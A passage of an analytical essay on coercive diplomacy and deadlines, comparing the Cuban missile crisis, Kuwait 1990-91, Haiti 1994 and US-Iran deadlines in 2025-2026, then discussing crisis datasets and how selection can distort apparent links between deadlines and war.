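In October 1962, American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. On 22 October, Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, but set no deadline. American forces prepared for an air strike and an invasion. On 27 October, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended attacking by Monday the 29th.

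That Saturday evening the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports that the president wanted an answer the next day, but that this was "a request, and not an ultimatum". Robert Kennedy's own account, *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), also denies that he gave an ultimatum. But he told Dobrynin that the United States needed a commitment by the next day, and that it would remove the bases if the Soviet Union did not.

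That was an ultimatum, though he denied it. His denial meant the president could wait without breaking a public promise if Sunday passed without an answer, and Khrushchev could comply without seeming to obey an order.

President Kennedy demanded only the removal of the missiles from Cuba, not the end of Fidel Castro's government. In return he offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance about the American missiles in Turkey. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, reported that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey but needed four or five months and could say nothing in public. Robert Kennedy wrote in his memorandum that there could be no deal, and someone crossed out by hand the sentence about four or five months. But Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, reported that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding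 on 30 October. According to the National Security Archive, the president wanted it kept secret so that the public and NATO allies would not see it as a concession to blackmail. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba on 28 October, and the missiles in Turkey were gone by the following April.

It isn't clear how much the deadline contributed. In *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali find that Khrushchev had proposed retreating before Dobrynin's report reached the leadership in Moscow. On their account, the report led him to reply sooner but did not change his mind.

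It is also uncertain whether Kennedy would have attacked. Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis* finds that the documents do not settle what he would have done if Khrushchev had refused. In 1987 Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, disclosed that Kennedy had arranged for the head of the United Nations to propose, if necessary, a public trade of the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. The blockade could have continued for weeks, but waiting was risky because the missiles were becoming ready to fire and another plane might be shot down. Robert Kennedy warned Dobrynin that if the Americans fired back, they would start a chain reaction that would be hard to stop.

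### Kuwait: an army that was hard to hold back

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. By early November the United States had about 230,000 troops in the region, mainly to defend Saudi Arabia, and planned to rotate them. On 8 November President George H. W. Bush announced a reinforcement large enough for an attack. The next day his defence secretary said there would be no rotation, so units that might have relieved the troops already there would join them instead. By the deadline the United States had more than 400,000 troops in the region.

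On 29 November the UN Security Council's *Resolution 678* (1990) gave Iraq "one final opportunity" and authorised states working with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq withdrew by 15 January. The resolution permitted an attack after that date but did not require one, so the coalition could legally have waited.

In practice, waiting would have been difficult. The troops would have grown tired without relief, and sending some of them home would have weakened the threat. Ramadan would begin in mid-March, and the summer heat would follow. David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told a Senate committee that he worried less that the United States would choose to fight than that the deployment would cause it to. William Crowe, another former chairman, wanted to give economic sanctions a year or more. The November reinforcement had made such a long wait much harder because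 it gave the coalition a temporary military advantage, like that of the army in the earlier example that had to go home at the end of October. A smaller force could have stayed longer, but its threat to retake Kuwait would have been less convincing.

Bush offered talks the day after the vote, but the two governments quarrelled over dates. Iraq suggested that the American secretary of state, James Baker, come to Baghdad on 12 January, which Bush thought too close to the deadline. Baker and the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, met in Geneva on 9 January and talked for more than six hours. Aziz read a letter from Bush to the Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein, but refused to take it because he considered its language inappropriate between heads of state. Baker offered only that the coalition would not attack Iraq if it left Kuwait.

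Aziz told Baker that Iraq had been expecting war and that its government would survive one. He did not accuse Baker of bluffing. This suggests that Iraq believed the threat but did not think war would be bad enough to justify giving in. The evidence is weak, because a foreign minister has good reason to sound unafraid and the decision was not Aziz's to make. But it fits what Saddam had told the American ambassador the previous July, that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. Saddam could believe that an attack was coming and still expect the Americans to tire of the war before Iraq did.

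Saddam may also have doubted that leaving Kuwait would make him safe. In *Deterrence and Compellence in the Gulf* (1992), the political scientist Janice Gross Stein argues that he thought the United States was determined to bring him down whatever he did. If he believed this, a more credible threat would have done little to make him withdraw.

The coalition began bombing on 17 January, Iraqi time. Five weeks later Iraq accepted a Soviet plan to withdraw in three weeks. Bush insisted on a withdrawal within one week and gave Iraq until noon on 23 February to begin. The ground attack started hours later and was over in about four days. The bombing seems to have changed Iraq's view of how much it would lose in the war, but by then the coalition wanted a faster withdrawal than Iraq was offering.

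### Haiti: agreement with the planes in the air

General Raoul Cédras led the coup that overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991. Deseret News' *Invasion of Haiti Is Barely Averted* notes that he agreed to give up power by 30 October 1993 but broke that promise. Earlier that October, an American ship carrying troops turned back when a hostile crowd gathered at the docks in Port-au-Prince. The junta therefore had some reason to doubt American threats.

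On 15 September 1994 President Bill Clinton told the junta on television that its time was up. According to The Carter Center's *President Carter Leads Delegation to Negotiate Peace With Haiti*, Cédras had asked former president Jimmy Carter to mediate. Clinton sent Carter with Senator Sam Nunn and the retired general Colin Powell, and they arrived on Saturday 17 September. The US government wanted the talks to end by midday on Sunday because the invasion was due that night. The Independent reported that 6,000 first-wave troops were waiting on ships off the coast while Carter insisted on more time.

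Late on Sunday afternoon Carter told Clinton by telephone, "It's the best we can get." By then 2,900 paratroopers were in the air, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The junta's leaders agreed to let Aristide return and to step down by 15 October, or sooner if parliament passed an amnesty. The agreement did not name them or require them to leave the country, and it used the phrase "early and honorable retirement". The planes turned back, and American troops landed peacefully the next day.

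Clinton said that the agreement came only because of the "credible and imminent threat", and that the Haitians signed after learning that paratroopers had begun boarding their planes. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that others already disputed this. Representative Ronald Dellums thought the threat had affected the timing but that diplomacy had produced the result. Cédras's earlier broken promise supports Clinton's version, since a settlement not backed by military force had already failed.

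But the news from the airfield nearly ended the talks. In his memoir *My American Journey*, Powell recalls that Cédras's deputy burst in to report that the paratroopers were getting ready, and accused the Americans of using the negotiations as cover. The junta could have taken the preparations as proof of resolve or of bad faith, much as American officials did with Japan's in 1941.

### What the war over Kuwait had in common with the peaceful cases

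| Crisis | Could the date move without disgrace? | Cost of keeping forces in place | Demand | Face-saving concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1958–59 | Yes, once talks had begun | Almost none | Western troops leave West Berlin | A conference and a visit to the United States |
| Cuba, 1962 | Probably, because it was private | Bearable for weeks, with a risk of incidents | Remove the missiles | A public promise not to invade and a secret one on Turkey |
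| Kuwait, 1990–91 | With difficulty, after a public UN vote | Very high | Leave all of Kuwait | None |
| Haiti, 1994 | By hours | High once the planes had left | Give up power | Delay, an amnesty and an "honorable" exit |

Neither the size of the demand nor the pressure to act soon explains why the crisis with Iraq ended in war and the one with Haiti did not. The junta in Haiti had to surrender power altogether, while Iraq could have left Kuwait and kept its government and army. Clinton also had less time to act than Bush did.

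Kuwait is the only case without a face-saving concession, but a concession might not have prevented the war. On 14 January France proposed that Iraq begin withdrawing from Kuwait in return for a promise not to attack it and the prospect of a conference on the Middle East. The United States objected, and Iraq did not take up the offer. Bush also had a serious reason to refuse concessions, which would have rewarded Iraq for invading its neighbour.

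### Do George's conditions explain the outcomes?

George's *Forceful Persuasion* examines seven American cases, from the pressure on Japan before Pearl Harbor to the Gulf crisis, to find what makes threats work. It concludes that coercive diplomacy is more likely to succeed when the objective is clear, there is a sense of urgency, and the side making the demand is highly motivated and more motivated than its opponent. George adds that the opponent must fear an escalation it would find unacceptable, and that precise settlement terms help because they show the opponent where the demands will end. He also considers firm leadership and support at home and abroad important.

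The clarity of the demands does little to explain why the outcomes differed, because all four demands were fairly clear. Relative motivation fits Cuba, where Kennedy's demand mattered more to the United States than to the Soviet Union. It fits Haiti badly, because the junta was asked to give up power, and few things matter more to a junta.

Fear of escalation best explains the different outcomes. Khrushchev feared a nuclear war over Cuba, and Haiti's army of about 7,000 men had no chance against an invasion. But Saddam apparently expected to survive a war, and he did. In Berlin, both sides feared what might follow a clash on the access routes, which helps explain why Khrushchev settled for talks and the West agreed to them.

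It is hard to know how frightened an opponent is before it decides. *Reviving the Prospects for Coercive Diplomacy in Ukraine* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2022) opens with a passage in which George wrote that many of the critical variables are psychological. It would be circular to infer that Saddam was not afraid enough because he stayed. His remark to the ambassador is better evidence because he made it before the invasion.

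George drew his conditions from seven cases that included Cuba and the Gulf, so the conditions should fit those two. The second edition of *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, by George and Simons, covers the same seven crises, so it adds no independent test. Only Berlin and Haiti are new tests, and in Berlin the Soviet Union was making the threat.

These four cases cannot prove which of the differences mattered. Only the Kuwait crisis led to war, so anything peculiar to it could look like the cause. The four are famous, well-documented crises rather than a representative sample, so one war among them does not show how often crises with deadlines end in war. There is also no way to observe how any of them would have ended without a deadline. The outcomes depended partly on luck. Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that American planners did not know were there, and an invasion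 on the Joint Chiefs' timetable might have led to nuclear war.

### Making it easier to step back

The cases can show how a government might lower the risk. A face-saving concession works by making compliance less humiliating. Suppose an opponent expects 0.40 from war and 0.42 from complying, but its leader would lose 0.05 by looking beaten. Complying is then worth 0.37, and the opponent fights. If the government makes a concession that lowers its own payoff by 0.01 but reduces the humiliation by 0.04, complying is worth 0.41 and there is no war.

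The objection to offering a concession is that opponents who would have complied without it will hold out for it too. That matters little when the concession is as small as a few weeks' delay in Haiti. It matters more if the concession encourages others to invade their neighbours, as Bush feared. Kennedy limited this effect by keeping secret his promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. But because of the secrecy, many Americans believed for years that firmness alone had removed the missiles from Cuba, which is a dangerous belief to take into the next crisis.

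Movable deadlines involve a similar trade-off. Khrushchev could let his deadline lapse because he had described it as a period for talks and had no army waiting to attack, but the Western powers kept their troops in Berlin. In the earlier bargaining example, an opponent that knows the other side will extend the talks has no reason to accept the harsher demand. A government that wants to keep the pressure on can make its deadline hard to extend but easy to cancel once the opponent complies. Clinton's paratroopers would have landed that night if there had been no agreement, but they turned around once there was one. Germany's plan in 1914 did not allow for turning back once its troops had entered Belgium.

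The opponent must also believe that complying will stop the attack. Haiti's leaders had a signed text and three prominent Americans in the room with them. Saddam's foreign minister left the American letter on the table, and Saddam may have thought the United States would come after him even if he complied.

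## What happened when the United States set Iran deadlines in 2025 and 2026?

President Donald Trump set Iran several deadlines in 2025 and 2026 while his envoys negotiated and American forces gathered nearby. Two rounds of talks, in the spring of 2025 and in February 2026, ended in surprise attacks. During the war that followed the second attack, Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants within 48 hours, then kept moving the date until the two sides agreed on a ceasefire. Historians can't yet read the private records, so the evidence comes from news reports, briefings and public statements, many of them by people defending their own conduct.

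### Two months in 2025

The dispute is mainly about uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope U-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a weapon normally needs about 90%. In 2015 Iran agreed to a 3.67% limit in return for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched some of its uranium to 60%.

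In March 2025 Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing talks and setting a two-month deadline for a deal. He also threatened to bomb Iran if there was no agreement, and the United States sent long-range bombers to the Indian Ocean. The talks began on 12 April, with Oman as mediator. The two sides could not agree on whether Iran could keep enriching uranium at home, but they had planned a sixth round for 15 June.

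Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. Trump said he had given Iran 60 days and this was day 61, evidently counting from the start of the talks. On 19 June the White House said he would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

The deadline probably did not cause Israel's attack. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, months before Trump's letter, and had first planned to attack in April 2025. But the end of the 60 days may have given the United States less reason to hold Israel back. Iran was also in an awkward position, because a deal that satisfied Trump might not have satisfied Israel.

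### Nine days in February 2026

In January 2026 Iranian security forces violently suppressed anti-government protests, and the United States began its largest military buildup in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Talks resumed on 6 February, again with Oman mediating. During the talks Trump sent more forces and suggested that he might order a limited strike to make Iran "negotiate a fair deal", according to *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association, a US group that promotes limits on weapons.

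On 19 February Trump gave Iran "10, 15 days", which set a deadline between 1 and 6 March. On 26 February his envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, met the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Geneva. Oman's foreign minister said afterwards that an agreement was "within our reach", and the two sides arranged technical talks for 2 March. Trump said on 27 February that he was "not happy" with the progress. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing Khamenei and several military leaders.

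The attack came nine days after Trump's statement, before even the 10-day limit had run out. In the earlier bargaining example, a government that had announced a date for an attack had a reason to strike early, because its rival might feel safe until then. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, concludes that either Iran misread how long it had or Witkoff did not make the American timeframe clear. Trump may also have meant the 10 or 15 days to mislead Iran. The attackers gained from surprise, but that alone doesn't show that they planned the statement as a trick.

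### Forty-eight hours that lasted until April

Iran responded with missiles and drones and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. On 21 March Trump threatened to strike Iran's power plants if it did not reopen the strait within 48 hours. Two days later he postponed the strikes by five days. He then moved the deadline to 6 April, and finally to the evening of 7 April.

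Iran rejected a Pakistani draft for a 45-day truce in two phases and proposed its own ten-point plan. Shortly before the last deadline, the United States and Iran accepted a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had mediated. The timing fits the deadline effect, but it doesn't show that the threat produced the ceasefire, because both sides had other reasons to want a pause after more than five weeks of war.

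Trump could postpone this threat without losing much militarily, which was perhaps not true in February. His forces were already fighting, and power plants cannot be moved or hidden during an extension. An attack meant to kill a country's leaders depends on surprise, and each extra day gives them a chance to disperse. Extending the deadline still had a drawback, since Iran could see that refusing one deadline led to another.

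The ceasefire left the strait in dispute. American and Iranian negotiators met in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April but reached no agreement, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran the next day. Trump then extended the ceasefire without an end date. In June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the United States lifted the blockade. According to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), the memorandum gave them 60 days, until 17 August, to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions. But fighting resumed on 8 July, and the blockade resumed on 14 July. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes the collapse to conflicting positions on the strait.

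| Time limit | When it ended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two months for a nuclear deal, 2025 | About 12 June, on Trump's count | Israel attacked on 13 June |
| Two weeks to decide on joining Israel, 2025 | 3 July | The United States attacked on 22 June |
| "10, 15 days", 2026 | 1 to 6 March | The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February |
| 48 hours to reopen the strait, 2026 | 23 March, later moved to 7 April | Ceasefire from 8 April |
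| 60 days under the June memorandum, 2026 | 17 August | Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the date passed without a deal |

Iran therefore could not assume that it was safe from attack before a deadline, or that the United States would attack once the deadline passed.

### The standoff in December 2026

Shipping through the strait is still far below its prewar level. Xinhua quotes an Iranian naval commander as saying that five or six vessels pass each day, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war. That would be a fall of about 95%, though he has an interest in making Iran's control look complete. The United States has also tightened its sanctions since August, and IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'* reports the US Treasury's claim that these have halted Iran's oil trade.

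Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026) described new indirect contacts in September. That month Iran sent the United States a seven-day plan through Qatar. According to CNA's *Iran says ready to reopen Hormuz in two days*, Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the sixth day after the United States met its demands. These included ending the war on all fronts, lifting the blockade and oil sanctions, and releasing Iranian assets abroad.

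By early November Iran had shortened the plan to two days. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Iran gave Trump a two-day ultimatum on Sunday* (2026) reported on 8 November that Araghchi had issued a two-day ultimatum, but it seems to have mistaken the plan's length for a deadline. Araghchi wrote in his post, reproduced in Press TV's *Araghchi* (2026), that "Our 2-day proposal stands" and threatened that Iranian forces would "rain down hell" if the Americans chose war. He gave no date by which they had to answer. He explained the plan in Gulf News' *Iran's Araghchi unveils 48-hour plan to reopen vital Strait amid US negotiations*: the United States would take a set of measures on the first day, and the strait would reopen on the second. The next day Iran's foreign ministry spokesman called the plan a condensed version of the September proposal, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran warns US of 'hell' if attacks resume,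 says 2-day deal stands*.

Trump's own date is vague. *Trump says no rush on Iran decision, looks to next year* (Holland, 2026) reports that on 19 November he put off discussing new strikes until "after the beginning of the year" and added, "We've got time". A few days later, STL.News' *Trump Iran Ultimatum, Nov. 23* (2026) called the New Year an ultimatum, based on a Fox News interview in which Trump said he was inclined to resume strikes after it if there was no deal. On 1 December he still named no specific date for a decision, according to IBTimes UK. January therefore looks like a time when he may decide what to do, which puts less pressure on Iran than a promised attack date would. STL.News also relays a Kuwaiti newspaper's claim that the United States had given Iran four days to answer a proposal, but no American official has confirmed it.

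No direct talks are planned. Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 4 December that Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and end the blockade before any meeting, and that wide gaps remain. Vice President JD Vance, who leads the group around Trump that favours a deal, had met Qatari and Emirati officials the day before to make sure both were giving Iran the same message.

Both governments seem to think that waiting helps them. The Trump administration believes its blockade and sanctions are working. Iranian leaders can see that anger over the war and fuel prices contributed to Trump's party losing both houses of Congress in November. A similar belief on both sides made it easier to let a deadline pass in Berlin in 1959. But nobody was shooting in Berlin, whereas tankers in the strait are now hitting mines and Iran threatens to destroy the region's oil terminals if anyone attacks its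 energy plants.

### Had Trump decided before the Geneva round?

Davenport argues that Trump had probably decided to attack before the 26 February meeting, and that only complete Iranian capitulation there would have prevented it. The timing supports her, because two governments could hardly have begun planning such a large joint operation after the talks ended. But governments also prepare attacks that they later call off, as the United States did when its paratroopers turned back from Haiti. The best evidence would be an order or a private conversation from before the meeting, and none is public.

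Part of Davenport's argument also suggests that Trump was still undecided during the negotiations. She writes that Witkoff misunderstood Iran's position and that his accounts probably made Trump more impatient. Those accounts could have influenced Trump's decision only if he heard them before making it. He might have decided between the second and third rounds, which would fit both of her claims.

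### How far apart were the two sides?

The White House wanted Iran to end enrichment, dismantle its nuclear facilities and send its enriched uranium gas abroad. Iran offered to stop enriching for several years, then resume on a scale meant to fuel planned research reactors. It would enrich to as much as 20%, using up to 30 cascades (linked groups) of advanced centrifuges. In return it would accept broad inspections, keep no stock of enriched gas, and dilute its existing 60%-enriched uranium.

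Davenport doubts that these limits were strict enough to prevent Iran from building a weapon, though she relies on officials' descriptions because her organisation has not seen the document. Netanyahu wanted more from any deal, including a 300-kilometre limit on the range of Iran's missiles and an end to its support for armed groups in the region.

The gap was therefore wide, but this was an opening offer, and negotiators seldom begin with the least they will accept. Even Witkoff told reporters that the draft had some interesting features. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said in March that there had been "no alignment" on many issues but that a deal was "maybe" possible. His account is probably more reliable than the Omani mediator's, because he had less reason to exaggerate the progress. It suggests that two more days of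 talks would not have closed the gap, but it doesn't show whether two more months would have.

### Was Iran negotiating seriously?

Unnamed American officials said on the day of the attack that Iran had shown "no seriousness to achieve a real deal". Their main evidence was that Iran had refused free reactor fuel for life. Witkoff reasoned that if Iran only wanted to make medical isotopes, it would accept the fuel and give up enrichment. He also thought Iran was using a research reactor in Tehran as cover for stockpiling uranium that it could later use in a weapon.

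Davenport answers the second point with the IAEA's figures. Iran had 45.5 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium in fuel assemblies for the reactor, which uses about 5 to 7 kilograms a year. This was more than the reactor would need soon but too little for a bomb, and Iran would have had to turn it back into gas before enriching it further. The IAEA had also published the amount.

Iran's refusal of free fuel is weak evidence too. A country that wants a weapon would refuse it, but so would one that expects its supplier to stop deliveries in the next quarrel. Iran had seen Trump leave the 2015 agreement and join Israel's attack in 2025, and it has long treated enrichment as a national right. Iran still might not have signed a deal the United States could accept, and it may have inflated its plans for new reactors to justify a larger enrichment programme. But the officials' evidence doesn't show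 whether Iran was stalling or bargaining hard.

The officials also complained that Iran would not discuss its missiles. But Witkoff told reporters on 3 March that the administration had chosen to leave missiles to talks between Iran and its neighbours.

### Was time running out?

Some American statements made the attack sound preventive. Trump said on 4 March that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. If that were true, waiting until the technical talks on 2 March would already have been dangerous. But Grossi said inspectors saw no organised weapons programme, and Trump's own director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity since the 2025 strikes.

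The concern about missiles is harder to dismiss. An American official said Iran could make 100 a month, and a growing arsenal would let Iran do more damage in response to any later attack. This gradual shift in power gave the United States and Israel a reason to prefer an early war, but it doesn't explain why they attacked on 28 February rather than a few weeks later. Because the United States had left missiles out of the talks, even a perfect nuclear agreement would not have removed this motive for war.

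### Did the buildup push Trump to attack?

In February 2026, as in the 1990–91 crisis over Kuwait, the United States may have found it harder to wait because its military advantage would end when the troops went home. Trump had assembled his forces over several weeks, and withdrawing them without a deal or a strike would have looked like a retreat.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. No official has said publicly that the forces had to attack or leave by a certain day. The United States has since kept a blockade in place for months and put off its decision on new strikes, so it can evidently sustain a large deployment. The comparison is imperfect because the ships have a blockade to enforce while they wait.

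The buildup did make the attack possible, which is a different kind of influence. Without forces nearby, Trump would have had to keep talking or wait for them to arrive. Most plausibly, he attacked because he wanted terms Iran would not accept quickly, had little patience for a long negotiation, and had the means to act at once. Whether he decided before or after Geneva matters more for judging his envoys' good faith than for explaining the war. The attackers would have lost little except surprise by waiting until 2 March, so it is hard to argue that they had exhausted diplomacy.

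### Returning to talks after an attack

Negotiations resumed after the attacks. After June 2025, Iran and the United States took nearly eight months to resume their nuclear talks. After February 2026, they were exchanging proposals again within about five weeks, while the war was still going on. The biggest change was in Iran's preconditions for talks.

A variation on the earlier example shows why. Suppose a state expects 0.5 from talks with a sincere rival. If the rival is using the talks as cover for a surprise attack, the state expects only 0.32. It can also stay away and keep its forces on alert, which is worth 0.4. If it thinks the rival is sincere with probability $s$, talking is worth

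$$0.5s + 0.32(1-s)$$

which is more than 0.4 when $s$ is above about 0.44. A state that puts the chance at 0.8 will come to the talks. If an attack during the talks reduces its estimate to 0.2, talking is worth 0.356 and it will stay away.

The rival can bring it back by handing over something worth at least 0.044 in advance. Handing over something worth more than 0.08 would also show that the rival wants the meeting for more than cover for an attack, because surprise raises an attacker's payoff by only 0.08, from 0.4 to 0.48.

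Iran's two-day plan follows this pattern, since the United States would have to act before Iran did. But whatever the United States gives first has to be hard to take back. The United States lifted its blockade in June and reimposed it less than four weeks later, so lifting it again would reassure Iran much less than money Iran had already withdrawn from an unfrozen account. The United States has a similar worry, since Iran could reopen the strait and then close it again.

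According to Ravid, Vance and his colleagues said they would not make concessions just to get a meeting. They have reason to refuse, because one concession would encourage Iran to demand another before every round. Qatar has suggested smaller exchanges. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), citing the Associated Press, describes a draft under which the United States would lift the blockade and release some assets while Iran let inspectors into the bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait, and talks on the nuclear programme would follow. The United States objects to the arrangement for the strait that Iran has negotiated with Oman.

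Military pressure can bring a distrustful state to negotiate without a payment. Iran returned to talks in February 2026 as American forces gathered nearby, probably because refusing looked even more dangerous. But the same forces gave it little reason to believe that an agreement would keep it safe. On 5 December Araghchi said that Iran wanted conditions that would prevent further attacks, which is harder for the United States to promise credibly after attacking during negotiations.

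Killing an opponent's leaders also makes it harder for a negotiator to know which of the remaining leaders can make the others keep a bargain. On 1 March Trump said Iran's new leadership wanted to talk, but it was unclear whom he meant. Nine months later Qatar was dealing mainly with Iran's civilian leaders, while the United Arab Emirates had its own channel to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards.

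Iran's demands may reflect its bargaining power as much as its mistrust. Closing the strait gives it something to trade, and past attacks give it a convenient reason to ask for more. The two motives can't be told apart from its leaders' public statements. On 4 December President Masoud Pezeshkian said that "those who claim to be in favour of dialogue attacked us three times", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026). He added that Iran was still ready to talk.

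## What do crisis datasets and simulated crises show?

Comparing many crises could show whether deadlines and buildups raise the risk of war or merely accompany it. The comparison has to include crises that ended peacefully, which Reiter's count of preemptive wars leaves out, and record which crises had a deadline and a buildup. Each of the main datasets has only part of this information.

### Threats with and without troops

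A state makes a compellent threat when it threatens force to make another state change something, and a deterrent threat when it threatens force to keep things as they are. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state made a compellent threat against another, with an explicit demand for a material change such as leaving a territory. The dataset excludes threats made during wars and threats to rebel groups. It includes Robert Kennedy's message to Dobrynin in 1962.

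Sechser counts a threat as successful only if the target complied in full without being forced to. The coalition's threat against Iraq over Kuwait therefore counts as a failure, because the coalition had to fight to expel Iraq. By this measure, 87 of the 210 threats (41.4%) succeeded. CWP's *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025), a summary of a book chapter by the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, gives a historical success rate of 35%.

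Sechser also recorded whether the threatening state mobilised troops or made a conspicuous show of force. It did so in 162 episodes, and the target complied fully in 81 of them (50%). In the other 48 episodes, the target complied six times (12.5%). This fits the theory that mobilising makes a threat more believable.

But these figures measure only compliance, and a buildup could make both compliance and war more likely. Suppose that of 100 threats without troops, 12 succeed, 8 lead to war and 80 lead to neither. Of 100 threats with troops, 50 succeed, 25 lead to war and 25 lead to neither. In this example, troops more than quadruple the success rate but also more than triple the number of wars. Sechser also recorded whether the threatening state used force and whether at least 100 people on the target's side died, so researchers could check for this pattern.

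Governments that mobilise also tend to be the ones that mean their threats. Sechser kept bluffs and half-hearted demands in the data because a target can't know at the time that a threat is insincere. Many of these probably came without troops, which would lower the success rate of threats made without troops even if troops made no difference. But when a target gives in at once, the government has no time for a show of force, which would raise that rate.

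Other figures in the same dataset show how misleading such comparisons can be. States that spent more on their armed forces than their target succeeded 36.2% of the time, while those that spent less succeeded 59.6% of the time. Threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones succeeded in only 18.2% of cases, compared with 45.8% of other cases. Yet a government is unlikely to make its threats more effective by disarming. Sechser's explanation for the pattern is that giving in to a powerful state damages the target's reputation more, so the target has more reason to resist. Weak states may also make threats only when their prospects are unusually good.

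The dataset has no variable for deadlines. Sechser observes that compellent threats rarely include an explicit deadline, because leaders like to keep their options open. He says the idea that a firm deadline helps still needs testing.

### Are ultimata unusually dangerous?

*The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy* (Sweijs, 2023) collects 87 ultimata from 1920 to 2020 and argues against the usual view that ultimata are risky. It sorts them into four types: dictates, conditional declarations of war, bluffs and brinkmanship. Governments issue these types for different purposes. A government that has already chosen war may want a refusal, as Austria-Hungary did in 1914, while a government that is bluffing needs the other side to accept.

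The usual definition of an ultimatum requires a time limit. A collection of cases that all meet this definition can show that ultimatums often work, but not that the time limit is the reason. To test that, researchers need to compare them with similar demands that had no time limit.

In *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, Fey and Kenkel (2019) compared crises with and without ultimatums. Crises with an ultimatum were slightly less likely to become wars, but the difference could be due to chance.

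They argue that the form of the talks matters less than it seems. In the earlier bargaining example, 30 in every 100 crises still ended in war when a second demand was allowed. Because weak rivals can imitate stronger ones, all those who settle get the same terms and the strongest fight, whether the talks are long or consist of a single demand. If governments choose whichever form of talks suits them best, ultimatums should be no more likely than other forms to end in war.

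Fey and Kenkel's model assumes that how the two sides bargain does not affect what each would get from a war, and it explicitly leaves out surprise attacks. A growing army or a known attack date breaks that assumption. Their result is therefore fairly good evidence against ultimatums being dangerous in themselves, but much weaker evidence about ultimatums backed by a buildup.

Time pressure is even harder to study than ultimata. The widely used International Crisis Behavior dataset counts an episode as a crisis only if there is a threat to a state's basic values, a heightened chance of fighting and a finite time to respond. Every crisis in it therefore involves some time pressure, so researchers can't use it to compare crises with and without time pressure. Sechser points out that the dataset may also miss some of the most successful threats, because a target that gives in immediately never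 faces a heightened chance of fighting.

*Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, 2024) describes a dataset of individual moves within international crises over about a hundred years. Data this detailed could help researchers begin to separate crises in which troops moved before anyone set a deadline from those in which they moved afterwards.

### How selection could produce the pattern

Suppose 100 crises are dangerous and 100 are mild. Dangerous crises end in war 40% of the time and mild ones 5% of the time, whatever anyone does. Governments combine a deadline with a military buildup in 80 of the dangerous crises but only 20 of the mild ones.

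| | With a deadline and buildup | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous crises | 32 wars in 80 (40%) | 8 wars in 20 (40%) |
| Mild crises | 1 war in 20 (5%) | 4 wars in 80 (5%) |
| All crises | 33 wars in 100 (33%) | 12 wars in 100 (12%) |

In this example, the combination has no effect on the risk of war, although it seems to almost triple it. Among equally dangerous crises, the rate of war is the same in both columns.

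In practice, researchers have to judge how dangerous each crisis was from incomplete records. Suppose they misclassify one crisis in five. Among the crises they call dangerous, about 38% of those with a deadline and buildup now end in war, compared with about 23% of those without. This large false effect remains even though they tried to compare equally dangerous crises. When a careful statistical study finds a modest link between deadlines and war, the link may therefore be due entirely to differences in danger that the study failed to measure.

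Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose there are 100 dangerous crises and 100 mild ones, and the combination raises the risk of war from 40% to 50% in the dangerous crises and from 5% to 10% in the mild ones. But governments avoid provoking rivals they expect to fight, so they use it in only 20 of the dangerous crises and in 80 of the mild ones. Then 18 of the 100 crises with the combination end in war, compared with 33 of the 100 without it. The combination looks safe because governments use it mostly in mild crises. Selection could be hiding a similar effect in Fey and Kenkel's data, although they have a good theoretical reason to expect no difference.

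### The dispute over arms races

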